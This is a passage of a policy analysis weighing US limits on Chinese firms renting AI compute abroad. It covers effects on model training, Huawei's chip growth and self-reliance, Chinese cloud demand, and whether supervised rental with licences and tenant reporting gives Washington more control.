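The strongest argument for the limits is that Chinese companies cannot quickly replace the compute they rent. IAPS calculates that if reports of 670,000 rented H100-equivalents were correct, renting would raise China's compute by about 60 per cent in 2026. ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster alone would have had the peak performance of about 82,000 H100s. ByteDance would need more than 160,000 units of Huawei's best chip to match it, and other Chinese companies want the same chip.

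Closing such a large source should slow the training of leading models. The effect will be smaller than these figures suggest, because companies can draw on stockpiles and middlemen may lease capacity for them in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan, as an analyst quoted by Hindustan Times expects. The November rule covers data centres in those countries, but only if the supplier or operator knows, or ought to know, who the user is. Chinese companies can also still rent capacity in the United States. Companies that build applications on existing models will be little affected. The founder of a Chinese education company told AFP that few such firms train their own models, and those that do can manage without the best chips (The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*).

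Rental limits do less to serve the military purpose that BIS gives for its chip controls. If some weapons work needs only modest compute, a military laboratory can do it on domestic or smuggled chips, or on a rental below the threshold. The limits are better suited to keeping China's most capable general models behind America's, which matters for security mainly if those models have military uses that smaller ones lack. BIS has asserted since 2023 that they do. Recent evidence that leading models can break into well-defended computer networks makes this more plausible, at least for cyber attacks.

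### The case that the limits speed Chinese self-reliance

Some evidence now supports the objection that restrictions push Chinese companies towards domestic chips. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to grow by at least 60 per cent to about $12 billion in 2026, according to *Financial Times* figures in Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*. Alibaba's chief executive said the company would increasingly train its Qwen models on chips from its subsidiary T-Head. Developers who rewrite their software for these chips will have less reason to return to Nvidia's, even if Washington later relaxes the rules.

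Huawei's growth came from orders placed before the rental limits, and Beijing was already steering companies away from H200s. So the limits add demand when Huawei already can't make enough chips. More customers will not quickly raise CXMT's output of usable memory, though the revenue and political backing may help over several years. That makes the objection weak for 2027 and stronger for the 2030s. It would also be stronger if Epoch AI has underestimated Chinese manufacturing, and weaker if the United States and its allies keep chipmaking equipment out of China.

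The related claim that customers will move to Chinese clouds has less support so far. Chinese developers who lose their foreign rentals can turn to Alibaba or Tencent at home, but those companies are also short of chips. Customers from other countries face no ban, though some may choose a Chinese provider to avoid the new questions about their owners. Alibaba would be the obvious beneficiary, but it warned that the rule could affect its own data-centre expansion abroad because the headquarters test also covers its foreign subsidiaries. Alibaba's AI cloud and computing revenue rose by 53 per cent in the July–September quarter, but that was before the rule.

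### The case for renting instead of exporting

A third view is that Chinese companies will get compute somehow, and that it is better for them to rent it because a provider keeps records of a tenant's use and can cut the tenant off. *Governing Through the Cloud* rates closing accounts as "highly feasible", since providers already do it routinely. Nvidia also made a commercial argument in a statement quoted by TechRadar, calling data centres and clouds built on American chips "the foundation that American model and application makers need to compete worldwide".

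Cutting off access only limits future use. A tenant that has finished training can copy the model's weights to China, and closing the account afterwards does not recover them. To prevent this, a provider would have to recognise the problem during the weeks or months of training, but hardware readings do not reveal a military purpose. The provider must also be willing to act, and one like Aolani would have been reluctant to lose ByteDance, its main tenant. The US government could press such a company by withholding its next chips, but it could not close the account itself, and Nvidia's tracking tool cannot switch the chips off.

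Records are also only a potential advantage. Malaysia's government had no details of data centres' Chinese customers when the November rule came out. The first ChinaTalk article argues that the United States cannot know how China uses American compute without some form of customer identification. Unrestricted rental did not give Washington the information or control that supporters of renting describe.

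The argument is more persuasive when the alternative is selling H200s to China, where BIS has no good way to check who uses them. If Chinese companies will get that compute anyway, hosting it in Malaysia or Singapore would give the United States more influence over it, at least where the host government cooperates. Blackwell chips are a harder case because they are much faster, and one large training run may be all a developer needs.

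The November rule could allow supervised rental, since BIS will consider licence applications case by case. A licence could require the operator to name the tenant, report the tenant's compute use every month, suspend the account on request and let American officials inspect the logs. BIS could enforce those terms by refusing the operator's next shipment.
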